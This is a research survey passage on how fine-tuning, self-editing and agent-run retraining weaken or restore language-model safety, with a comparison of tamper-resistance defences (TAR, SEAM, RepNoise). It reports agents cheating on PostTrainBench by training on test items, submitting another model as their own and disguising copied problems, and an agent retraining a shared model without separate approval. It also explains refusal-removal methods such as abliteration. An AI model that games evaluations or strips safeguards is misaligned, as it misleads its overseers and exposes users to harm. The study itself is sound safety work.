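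In another demonstration, the updated model memorized sensitive information and later reproduced it without access to the source. An agent that builds its training data from logs or internal documents could easily include a password or a customer's details. Once these are in the weights, restricting access to the original file or deleting it no longer protects them. Anyone who can prompt the model may be able to extract them.

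Both changes affected every service and coding agent that used the shared model. Retraining the model because one colleague wanted better results for kelp could therefore stop it from refusing certain requests from users of other applications.

### Separate approval for training and deployment

Training and deploying models are both legitimate engineering tasks that an organisation may have good reasons to give an agent. Irregular is concerned that together they can produce a lasting change that nobody separately authorised. It proposes that the organisation decide whether the agent's task includes changing the model at all, and that it have a process for evaluating and approving the resulting model.

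Training a model and deploying it need separate approvals. Permission to train comes before the new model exists, when nobody can say what it will refuse. A test before deployment finds only the problems that someone thought to test for. In the kelp case, a test of translation accuracy would have shown a clear success. Irregular warns that the full effects of training are hard to determine, which is a reason to limit when agents may train a model rather than rely entirely on testing it afterwards.

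These approvals are a check on the agent only if it cannot grant them to itself. If it holds the credentials to install a new model, a written rule against doing so depends on the agent remembering and following it. An AI reviewer also needs some independence, because if it ran on the shared model, every update it approved would change the reviewer too.

### How good agents are at retraining models

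Irregular's agents had more trouble completing an update than proposing one. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do the training itself. It used four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters: two Qwen3 models, Google's Gemma-3-4B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B. For each pairing of a model with one of seven tests, an agent had ten hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, to raise the model's score as far as it could. The agent could search the web but received no training code, data or suggested settings. Renting the chip cost up to about $30 per pairing.

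In one run, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Gemma-3-4B better at HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It wrote a LoRA training script and a filter to keep the test problems out of its training data, then started training on about 203,000 examples. The job ran out of time after almost six hours, so the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and tried again. The trained model wouldn't load because a file was missing, so the agent found and downloaded it, then trained once more on 30,000 examples. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3% in 9 hours and 20 minutes, and using Claude cost $4.62.

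The best agent overall ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares its models with the untrained base models and with the official versions that the developers had trained to follow instructions. Each score is an average over the four models.

| Test | Base model | Base model shown examples | Trained by the Opus 4.6 agent | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
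| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The agent tripled the base models' average, but much of that gain was fairly easy to get. Base models often fail these tests because they answer in the wrong format, and putting a few worked examples in the prompt raises their average to 18.1% without any training.

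The remaining lead of 5.1 points comes entirely from function calling, in which a model turns a plain request into an exactly formatted command for a piece of software. Each test's weight in the average is proportional to

1 / (official score − base score)

which gives function calling only about 7.5% of the total. The agent's models led the prompted base models by 74.2 points on that test, and 74.2 × 0.075 is about 5.6. On the other six tests taken together, ten hours of training did slightly worse than a few examples in the prompt.

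On some narrow tasks, agents beat the official versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version, and an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. Unlike the official versions, the agents' models had to be good at only one thing.

Translating requests into kelp is very similar to function calling, so Irregular's agent was attempting the kind of retraining that agents do best. Removing refusals is also a narrow task with an easily measured result. An agent that is far from able to build a good general assistant could still remove an existing assistant's refusals. Rank and colleagues did not test for this, and their base models had no safety training to lose.

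More capable agents were much more likely to finish. Many Qwen3 Max runs ended within three hours without a valid model, even though it ran in the same software as the Claude models. The leading agents were also improving quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9%, Opus 4.5 reached 17.1% two months later, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2%. These results date from March 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and other newer models, so today's agents would probably do better.

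### Cheating on the test

The rules of PostTrainBench barred agents from training on the test questions or submitting a different model. Rank and colleagues used a language model to check the agents' code and data, and in one round it flagged 23 violations by five agents. MiniMax M2.5 put ten copies of all 448 science test questions in its training data. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted an official Qwen model as its own work.

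Some violations may have been mistakes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used the function-calling questions as training data, but they were stored online under the label "train". It is harder to excuse Opus 4.6 for copying HumanEval problems into its data and, in one case, adding a suffix to the function names, which made the copying less obvious. It received 12 flags in 84 runs, eight of them for HumanEval. Flagged runs got the base model's score, which may partly explain Opus 4.6's poor HumanEval result.

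Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since the top-scoring agent also broke the rules most often. But the second-place agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no violations, so an agent can be good at training models without being prone to cheating.

In the case most relevant to Irregular's controls, an agent seems to have lost track of a rule. Rank and colleagues gave agents a key to OpenAI's service and told them to use it only for scoring answers. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use the service to generate training data. After hours of failed training, it did so anyway, without mentioning the rule again. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had probably dropped out of the text the agent could see. An instruction not to retrain a shared model could disappear in the same way during a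 long maintenance job, but an agent without the necessary access permission would still be unable to retrain the model.

### A stronger model edits a weaker one

Agents in PostTrainBench mostly used ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT tested whether a model could edit another model's weights directly instead of training it. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a far less capable model with under a billion parameters, and asked it to improve the small model's mathematics.

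Astra could inspect the weights with Python, run the small model a limited number of times and test changes on practice problems, but it could not write a training loop. It found that the small model often got stuck repeating itself, a fault that Qwen's documentation warns about, and corrected this by changing about 0.016% of the weights. Franzen (2026) reports these results in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*.

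| Measure | Original | Edited by Astra |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, a test of following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers cut off at the length limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The small model probably learned no new mathematics. Most of the gain came from finishing answers that it had previously failed to complete because it repeated itself. Astra took 80 runs of code and 20.3 hours to find the edit, including nearly five hours waiting for a service to come back. Franzen points out that the experiment did not show that direct editing is faster, cheaper or better than training.

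Critics also questioned how new the skill was. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reports that Sean Goedecke argued Astra had followed the same steps as a human machine-learning researcher, and that Matthew Honnibal called the work misleading for mixing up what models can do with raw weights alone and what they can do with code. Both objections weaken the claim that Astra has a special sense for weights, but they matter less for safety training, because an AI that reliably does what a competent researcher would do can already replace that researcher in an attack.

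The edit works like abliteration, except that Astra removed a direction associated with repetition. People wrote Heretic and similar programs to target refusal, whereas Astra started from a complaint about poor mathematics and worked out for itself which behaviour to remove and where. A model that can modify others with that skill could look for safeguards that no existing program targets, though the MIT group did not ask Astra to do so.

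### Models that edit themselves

In an earlier paper, *Self-Adapting Language Models*, a model wrote its own fine-tuning data and chose settings for the update, and an ordinary training algorithm then changed the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models of four sizes access to their own weights and asked each to improve its answers to mathematics problems. The software blocked any training, so the models had to change their weights without a training algorithm. In each session, a model could run itself up to 20 times and run code up to 200 times.

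The software also included a ready-made operation that weakens a chosen direction u in the output of a grid of weights W:

W − α u uᵀW

With α = 1 and u set to the refusal direction, this is the abliteration formula. The 27-billion-parameter model used the formula with α = 0.05. It took the difference between its activations on answers it finished and on answers that ran out of space, and removed 5% of that difference from one early layer. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

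In a later series of eight sessions, the software tested each edit once on reserved problems, and the model then decided whether to keep it. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in three. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8%, by changing one setting in every layer of a certain type so that fewer answers ran out of space. Fan and colleagues describe this as a step towards models that keep upgrading themselves. But every session started from the original weights, so the experiment does not show an improved model improving itself further.

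The smaller models did badly. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models added random noise to their weights. The 4-billion-parameter model eventually withdrew its edits, but the 9-billion-parameter model submitted one that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-improve emerges with scale. The evidence for a size threshold is thin, because it comes from one family of models and the largest model had more sessions than the others. In its one session with the same answer length as the smaller models, the 27-billion-parameter model also failed to improve itself, but it recognised that its edit had failed and withdrew it. It found its first successful edit when shorter answers made testing faster. Its success seems to have depended as much on judging its own results as on knowing what to change.

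In another task, the 27-billion-parameter model had to repair a copy of itself in which the researchers had overwritten eight rows of one weight grid with strong noise. The damaged copy solved none of 200 test problems. The model's only information was that some values were corrupt. It first edited the earliest layers, which didn't help. It then compared the largest weight in each grid with the median, found one in layer 30 that was 1,397 times the median, and capped the extreme values in that grid and 19 others. Accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged grid, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the model had found the fault but lost much of the benefit by also editing the other grids.

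Damage from tampering may therefore protect a model less than it seems to, because a modifying model that can find and repair the damage might recover some of the lost ability. However, the fault in this experiment was in one place and easy to see in the numbers, whereas fine-tuning spreads small changes across many weights.

Attempting edits like these doesn't require a frontier model. Many organisations could host a 27-billion-parameter model, and the sessions that produced its largest gains each took a few hours on a single chip. The check used to screen out the model's bad edits to itself scored only mathematics, so an edit that improved accuracy and also removed a refusal would have passed.

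## Retraining with no harmful aim, and retraining to restore safety

Most fine-tuning, like the retraining that Irregular's coding agent did, is not meant to weaken refusals. Its effect on safety depends on the training method and on whether "safety" means refusing harmful requests or taking care with ordinary ones.

### Harmless examples can weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi's group showed that a few harmful examples can undo a model's safety training and that harmless examples can weaken it too. For the harmless examples, they used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. One pass through Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama-2-7B-Chat's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the rates much further, to 92% and 80%,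 but a customer who uploads Alpaca can weaken a model's safety training without meaning to. On Llama-2, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened it more. When the researchers mixed between 250 and 1,000 safety examples into GPT-3.5 Turbo's Alpaca data, the trained model still answered about a fifth of the harmful requests.

Newer models can lose much more of their safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca for five passes, at a learning rate that the 2023 paper had called aggressive.

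| Training on Alpaca | Harmful requests answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Training all the weights badly damaged this model. After 100 examples it lost a fifth of its MMLU score, twice the loss TamperBench allows on its own exam, and after 5,000 it scored little better than guessing. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is more informative, because after 100 examples it answered 63.6% of harmful requests, up from 7.3%, while its MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%. LoRA protected both models well when there was little training data, but less well as the data grew.

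The choice of training examples affects how much safety a model loses. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples least similar in their training effect to harmful data, it answered 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on a random 100. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies more damaging examples, which pair harmless requests that the model at first refuses with ordinary helpful answers. It examines when learning to comply with these requests carries over to harmful ones. An agent asked to fix needless refusals would naturally collect this sort of data.

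The type of training also matters. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating examples, and a program rewards the correct ones. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found that this improved reasoning without weakening safety.

### Safety that lasted through later training

The best evidence that safety training can last comes from research on agents. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks that an agent attempts with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but easy to carry out dangerously. One request is to free as much disk space as possible, and a safe agent should work out that it must not delete important files. A judge model gives each attempt separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

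Plaut expected helpfulness training to erode the safety training that developers had already given four open-weight models. But the models were unsafe on the test tasks even before this training. When a user asked to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying by how much, Qwen 2.5 7B chose 1,500 mg and updated the record. Plaut therefore trained the models for safety first, using DPO and LoRA on pairs of better and worse attempts at the tasks. After this stage, Qwen asked the user to confirm the dose. Plaut then trained the same models for helpfulness alone.

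To measure how much safety remained, Plaut compared three versions of each model:

persistence = (B − H) / (S − H)

S is the safety score after safety training only, H the score after helpfulness training only, and B the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. For example, if S were 2.5, H 1.5 and B 2.34, persistence would be (2.34 − 1.5) / (2.5 − 1.5), or 84%. Plaut ran every experiment at two values of β, the DPO constant that limits how far a model may move from its starting point. The lower value allows more movement.

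| Model | Persistence, β = 0.05 | Persistence, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 89% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 79% | 64% |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% | 105% |
| Average | 84% | 84% |

The 105% would mean that helpfulness training made Qwen slightly safer, but the difference is within the margin of error. The tests used tasks the models had not trained on and a different judge from the one whose scores guided the training, so the models had not simply learned one judge's preferences.

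This is consistent with the work on Alpaca, because the two lines of research measure different behaviour. Refusing a harmful request means not doing what the user wants, so training on thousands of compliant answers directly discourages it. Checking a dose before changing it, however, is part of doing the job well. Plaut suggests that safety and helpfulness overlap in this setting, so a safety-trained agent is already close to a good solution for helpfulness. But the overlap can't be large, because the safer models were consistently less helpful across all the training runs. Plaut also cites two 2025 studies in which training agents to be more capable weakened their refusal of harmful requests.

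The training also differed. Plaut used only LoRA, which also preserved refusals in Guo's small runs. Plaut's safety stage used the same kind of task as the later training, whereas a developer's general safety training may be less similar to a customer's later fine-tuning.

The helpfulness training may instead have been too weak to change much. When Plaut trained for helpfulness first, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gains survived the later safety training, as one would expect if the safety examples had a stronger effect. Plaut doubts this explanation but has not ruled it out. The 84% is evidence that carefulness can survive further training in four fairly small models on one benchmark. It provides little evidence about whether a refusal would survive retraining by an agent like Irregular's.

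### Agents that train on their own work

Some agents improve by generating their own practice tasks and training on the results. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call it "misevolution" when this process goes wrong without anyone intending harm. They compared released models from before and after three kinds of self-training:

- In Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems and solves them, and a Python program checks the solutions.
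- In AgentGen, a model writes simulated environments and planning tasks, which then provide the training data for an agent.
- In SEAgent, an agent practises using a computer on tasks that get harder as it improves.

Safety fell after all three. The table gives some of the results, including those on HarmBench's 400 harmful requests and a set of 160 requests for malicious code.

| Model and measure | Before | After |
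|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero 7B, safe answers on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% |
| Absolute Zero 14B, safe answers on HarmBench | 64.8% | 57.0% |
| Absolute Zero Coder 7B, safe answers on HarmBench | 70.5% | 63.5% |
| Absolute Zero Coder 7B, refusals of malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Absolute Zero Coder 14B, refusals of malicious code | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| SEAgent, unsafe computer tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |

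The 7-billion-parameter coder went from refusing 50 of the malicious-code requests to refusing one. It had practised only on coding problems, so the largest loss was in the area closest to its training. SEAgent at first refused to insert a horrific picture into a video to startle viewers, but after self-training it began the edit. It also became much more likely to fall for phishing websites. But it did better on some tasks, and each category in that test has only about a dozen cases.

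Shao and colleagues describe these results as a loss of safety alignment, but that is only partly right for Absolute Zero. Its 7B and 14B models started from Qwen base models, which had no safety training and already gave unsafe answers to more than a third of the HarmBench requests. Self-training weakened whatever caution they had picked up in pretraining. SEAgent and AgentGen, which began with a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained to follow instructions, are better tests of whether a developer's safety training lasts.

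Absolute Zero also complicates the finding that training with verifiable rewards can preserve safety, because it too rewards solutions that a program has checked. One difference is that its model also sets the problems, so nobody chooses what it practises. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training and tested the model every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. A single check early in a long run could therefore miss most of the loss.

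An agent can also become less safe without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder save strategies from past programming tasks. With those notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of malicious-code requests, down from 99.4%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a similar decline in agents whose experience came only from harmless tasks. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that complete a mixture of malicious and harmless tasks and save procedures for reuse. In 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method, a saved procedure later caused harm during a harmless task. Deleting a bad note is easier than undoing a weight change, but an organisation that tests for safety only after retraining would not find the note.

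### Masked or erased?

Several studies suggest that much of what safety training taught remains after fine-tuning, because a few safety examples can restore safe behavior. Guo and colleagues broke their models' refusals by training them on 100 Alpaca examples, then trained them on ten safety examples, and the rate of harmful answers returned to zero. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single safety example restored several models to their earlier level of safety, even after deliberate training on harmful data, with essentially no loss on ordinary tasks.

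Quick recovery suggests that some of the safety training survived, but a capable model might learn to refuse quickly anyway. Guo and colleagues looked for more direct evidence inside their models. In the fine-tuned Llama, the internal signal for refusal words still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliant words had become the stronger of the two. They also copied the last layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 97% of its preference for refusing. The 97% recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because the last layer's activations determine the next word almost directly.

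In another test, they made the fine-tuned models begin their answers with "I'm sorry". This cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version of Llama that had received the most extra safety training. But Qi and colleagues got nearly the same figure in 2024 from a Llama-2 base model with no safety training, so the test can't show that safety training survived.

*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) examines reasoning models, which often answer more harmful requests than comparable ordinary models. The researchers suspected that training in long written reasoning had hidden the models' safety behaviour. To test this, they scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the input it receives, once on reasoning problems and once on safety examples. They removed the weights that ranked in the top 40% for reasoning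 but not in the top 30% for safety. This made the models clearly safer, whereas removing a random 20% of weights made no difference.

The pruned models were only a tool, since nobody wants a reasoning model that can't reason. The repair method, SafeReAct, trains the full model to have the same activations on harmful prompts as its pruned copy has when it also sees a reminder not to write anything harmful. A second part of the training keeps the activations on reasoning problems close to their original values. If A is the mismatch on harmful prompts and R the mismatch on reasoning problems, then at step t of T the training minimises a multiple of

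(1 − t/2T) A + (t/2T) R

Training starts with all the weight on safety and ends with the two parts weighted equally. The whole repair is a LoRA add-on trained for 300 steps on one chip. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered on JailbreakBench, a standard set, and each model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
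|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Llama 8B | 33% | 0% | 88% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 45% | 1% | 92% | 91% |
| OpenThinker 7B | 43% | 0% | 93% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 23% | 0% | 94% | 94% |

The method also cut the rate of harmful answers from 66% to 6% in a medical model and from 47% to 3% in a financial one. The medical model's score on a medical exam fell by three points. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed at 4% or below. A rival method, which trained the reasoning models on 50,000 prompts with written safe answers, took more than ten times as much computation. Models trained that way gave more harmful answers, and their mathematics scores fell by 13 to 25 points.

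SafeReAct uses no written refusals, so the ability to refuse must already have been in the models. Whether it came from earlier safety training is less certain. Li and colleagues point out that the DeepSeek-R1 models did not start from safety-trained ones, so their ability to refuse may have come from pretraining. The reminder in the pruned copy's prompt probably also helped produce the refusals. OpenThinker is the clearest case of masking, because it started from a safety-trained Qwen model.

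### An agent that corrects safety faults

In all these repairs, people decided what was wrong and designed the fix. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an automated alignment agent, built in a research programme at Anthropic, that does most of this work. A person or an auditing tool gives it one example of a target model behaving badly.

The agent first tries to find out how far the fault extends. It proposes a hypothesis about what kind of request triggers the fault, then generates 20 requests that should trigger it and 20 similar ones that are harmless. It measures how often the target fails and how often it wrongly refuses, then changes the hypothesis slightly and tries again. Ten rounds with five or six hypotheses each produce over 2,000 requests. The agent sets aside a tenth of the hypotheses, chosen to be unlike the rest, to test whether a fix carries over to new situations.

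It then fine-tunes the target with LoRA on a mixture of corrected answers to the triggering requests, normal answers to the harmless ones, and general examples that the target answered before training. After each run, it reads the logged results and adjusts the mixture, the learning rate and other settings. The aim is a failure rate below 5% and a loss of at most 1% on tests of general ability, with as few wrong refusals as possible.

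Zhang and colleagues used it to correct three faults in Qwen-2.5-7B: sycophancy (here, dropping a correct answer when the user objects), political bias, and vulnerability to prompts that combine several simple jailbreaks. The repaired model did better on all three. Other researchers' tests show how far two of the fixes carried over.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 68.0% | 42.0% |
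| MMLU-Pro after the sycophancy fix | 52.9% | 52.4% |
| Political neutrality (higher is better) | 45.7% | 70.4% |
| MMLU-Pro after the neutrality fix | 52.9% | 52.4% |

The model failed on 5.3% of the agent's own set of unfamiliar sycophancy requests and wrongly held its position in 1.1% of the harmless cases. On the outside test, its failure rate was much higher, at 42.0%. The agent had corrected the fault as it understood it, but sycophancy also takes forms that its hypotheses didn't cover.

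Llama-3.1-8B was harder to repair. Settings that suited Qwen cut Llama's MMLU-Pro score from 46% to 12%. The agent avoided this damage by filling 85% of the training data with general examples, but that left little room for safety data. Sycophancy failures fell by just over two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers include such safety data in a model's main training instead of adding it afterwards.

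### Repair and removal compared

This loop resembles TamperBench's search for the most harmful version of a model, and very little in it is specific to safety. If the judge rewarded harmful answers instead of penalising them, the same agent could probably remove refusals. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but they published the code.

Restoring safety is harder than removing it. Removing refusals only requires getting the model to answer everything, whereas a repaired model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and still be good at its work. Repair therefore leaves more room for skill. On Llama, for example, the choice of settings determined whether retraining modestly repaired the model or ruined it. More capable agents may improve repair more than removal, which needs little skill, but no study has compared the two directly.

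Checking a repair is also harder than checking an attack. An attacker needs one working method and can see at once whether it works, while a repairer has to find every situation in which the model misbehaves, including any that someone has hidden. An agent that starts from an example of bad behaviour can't begin repairing a fault that nobody has seen. In 2023, Qi's group trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that each contained three trigger words, together with 100 safety examples. The model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of harmful requests, but to 63.3% when the trigger words were added.

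An agent that can repair models may not choose to. Rank and colleagues propose extending PostTrainBench to test whether agents follow safety rules while they train models, for instance when a prompt tells them to plant a backdoor. An organisation that controls its model's weights could run a repair after every update, including updates made by its agents, but this would not repair copies that other people hold.

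## Training a model to resist tampering

The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to build protection into it before release. Since 2023, researchers have published training methods meant to keep safeguards in place even when an attacker has the weights. Two prominent ones are TAR, which is designed to make an attack fail, and SEAM, which is designed to make a successful attack ruin the model. TAR made the clearest difference among TamperBench's hardened models.

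### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Ordinary safety training rewards a model for refusing with its current weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, a method that also rewards the model for refusing after someone has fine-tuned it on harmful examples. During training, the developer repeatedly attacks a temporary copy of the model, then changes the original so that the same attack would have left the copy safer.

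TAR starts from a model that already has a safeguard and minimises

λ₁ E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR measures the harm that remains after the attack, and E averages it over different attacks. L_retain measures how much ordinary ability the model has lost. It combines the usual error in predicting harmless text with how far this training has moved the model's activations on that text. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two losses. When the aim is to protect refusals, L_TR is the DPO loss, which is high if the attacked copy prefers a harmful answer to a refusal.

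The program takes 64 inner steps. In each one, it adjusts the copy's weights to make compliant answers to a batch of harmful requests more likely, as an attacker would. During these steps, it also computes L_TR for the attacked copy and the gradient of L_TR, which shows how the copy's weights would have to change to make it refuse again. In the outer step, the program discards the copy, averages those gradients, adds the gradient of L_retain and uses the total to update the original weights.

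Suppose a model has a single weight, equal to 1.00, and the attack is only one inner step long. If the gradient of the attacker's loss is 2 and every step size is 0.1, the attack moves the copy's weight to 1.00 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.80. Suppose the gradient of L_TR at 0.80 is −3, which means that a higher weight would make the attacked copy safer, and the gradient of L_retain at 1.00 is 0.1. With λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 1, the values that Tamirisa and colleagues used for refusals, the outer step gives

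1.00 − 0.1 × (0.1 × (−3) + 1 × 0.1) = 1.02

The original weight moves up, while the attack had pushed it down. This calculation is approximate because it applies a gradient computed at the attacked weights to the original ones. An exact calculation would have to trace how each change to the original weights affects all 64 attack steps, which isn't practical for a model with billions of weights.

Tamirisa and colleagues also used TAR to keep a model from recovering dangerous knowledge, and the results depended heavily on the choice of L_TR. When they rewarded the model for maximizing the attacker's loss, it learned to raise the loss sharply in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Rewarding the model for staying uncertain about the next word eventually held the attacker back throughout the simulated attack.

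In the developers' own tests, TAR was much better at restricting biosecurity knowledge than at preserving refusals. An undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 70.5% of a set of biosecurity questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. The TAR biosecurity version scored 28.1% before any attack and averaged 35.2% after 26 fine-tuning attacks. The TAR refusal version, however, complied with 63.9% of harmful requests after attacks, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The defence also reduced general performance. The refusal version's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10, and the biosecurity version lost 12.6 percentage points on MMLU subjects outside the restricted area.

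LoRA attacks and attacks with some unfamiliar learning rates succeeded more often. An early version of TAR also failed against attackers who trained the model first on harmless text and then on biosecurity text. After Tamirisa and colleagues added that attack to the simulated ones, the accuracy it recovered fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. TAR can therefore train a model to resist a particular attack, but the developer has to think of the attack before releasing the model.

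### SEAM: making harmful training backfire

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) observe in *Self-Destructive Language Models* that an attacker wants a model that is both harmful and useful. Their method, SEAM, is meant to ensure that training a model to be harmful also destroys its usefulness.

Let g_a be the gradient of the model's loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of its loss on harmless ones. SEAM adds this term to the training loss:

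L_sd = cos(g_a, g_b) = (g_a · g_b) / ( |g_a| |g_b| )

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Minimising it pushes the gradients apart, so that each step towards harmful answers is also a step away from good harmless ones.

For example, suppose that in a model with two weights, g_a is (3, 4) and the attacker's step size is 0.01. The attacker moves against the gradient, so the weights change by (−0.03, −0.04). The dot product of that change with each gradient is approximately the change in the corresponding loss.

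| Harmless gradient g_b | Cosine | Change in harmful loss | Change in harmless loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | −0.25 | −0.24 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (−4, −3) | −0.96 | −0.25 | +0.24 |

The attacker makes the same progress towards harmful answers in every row. In the last row, which shows the result SEAM is designed to produce, the model gets worse at ordinary work almost as fast as it gets better at harmful answers.

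The complete loss is L_ul + αL_up + βL_sd, with α = 1 and β = 0.01. L_ul makes harmful answers less likely before any attack, so an attacker has to train for longer and damages the model more. L_up trains the model to refuse. Wang and colleagues also tested the loss with each term removed in turn. Without L_sd, attacks left the model's abilities largely intact. Without L_up, the defence itself left the model doing little better than guessing.

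Before any attack, SEAM lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on four general tests only from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still learn ordinary tasks through fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues then trained it on 1,000 harmful examples at several learning rates. At low rates, it kept its abilities and gave few harmful answers. At the highest rate, its average score fell below 30%, which is close to guessing on some tests. TamperBench's limit on lost ability would exclude a model in that state.

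Wang and colleagues counted a model as compromised if its harmfulness score was above 10% and its average ability above 30%. None of their main attacks met both conditions. In a later test, they trained the defence on seven categories of harm and attacked with examples from the others. The gentlest of these attacks narrowly met both conditions, leaving the model with an average ability of 49.7% and a harmfulness score of 11.7%, still much lower than the undefended model's 27.1%. They also report that SEAM still worked when the attacker trained on harmless tasks at the same time, but they leave tests of attacks designed to preserve the model's ability for future work.

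### What changed when others ran the tests

Some defences work on a model's activations instead. *Representation Noising* (2024) describes RepNoise, a method that makes the activations on harmful text resemble random noise, so that an attacker's training has little to build on. The paper reports that the result depended heavily on the random seed, which fixes chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. The defence held through three passes over the harmful data with one seed, but failed after a single pass with another at the same learning rate.

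Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that small changes to a test can make these defences fail. They repeated the RepNoise developers' attack on the published model with the same code, data and settings, but shuffled the training examples. At two of the learning rates, the worst of five runs left the model almost as harmful as an undefended one. Repeating three of the original attacks on TAR with five seeds each also produced failures, as did using different training software, slightly different settings or a different prompt format in the evaluation.

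An attacker can make any of these changes without understanding the defence. They can also rerun a failed attack, so the defence has to withstand every attempt.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of TAR's problem to a software library that overrode their choice of random seeds. As a result, the test attacks presented their data only in orders already used in TAR's training. After they corrected the error, resistance was consistent for 500 steps and varied at 1,000. They had originally claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps.

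Casper and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field. Developers often report that their defences resist training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in outside tests the best defences last only around several hundred steps. Comparing examples with steps exaggerates the difference, because each step processes a batch of examples. In batches of 32, 10,000 examples take only about 313 steps. TAR's fall from 5,000 steps to 500 is a cleaner comparison because both figures are in steps. Casper and colleagues add that defences that survive longer training tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did in TamperBench.

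### Attacks that involve no training

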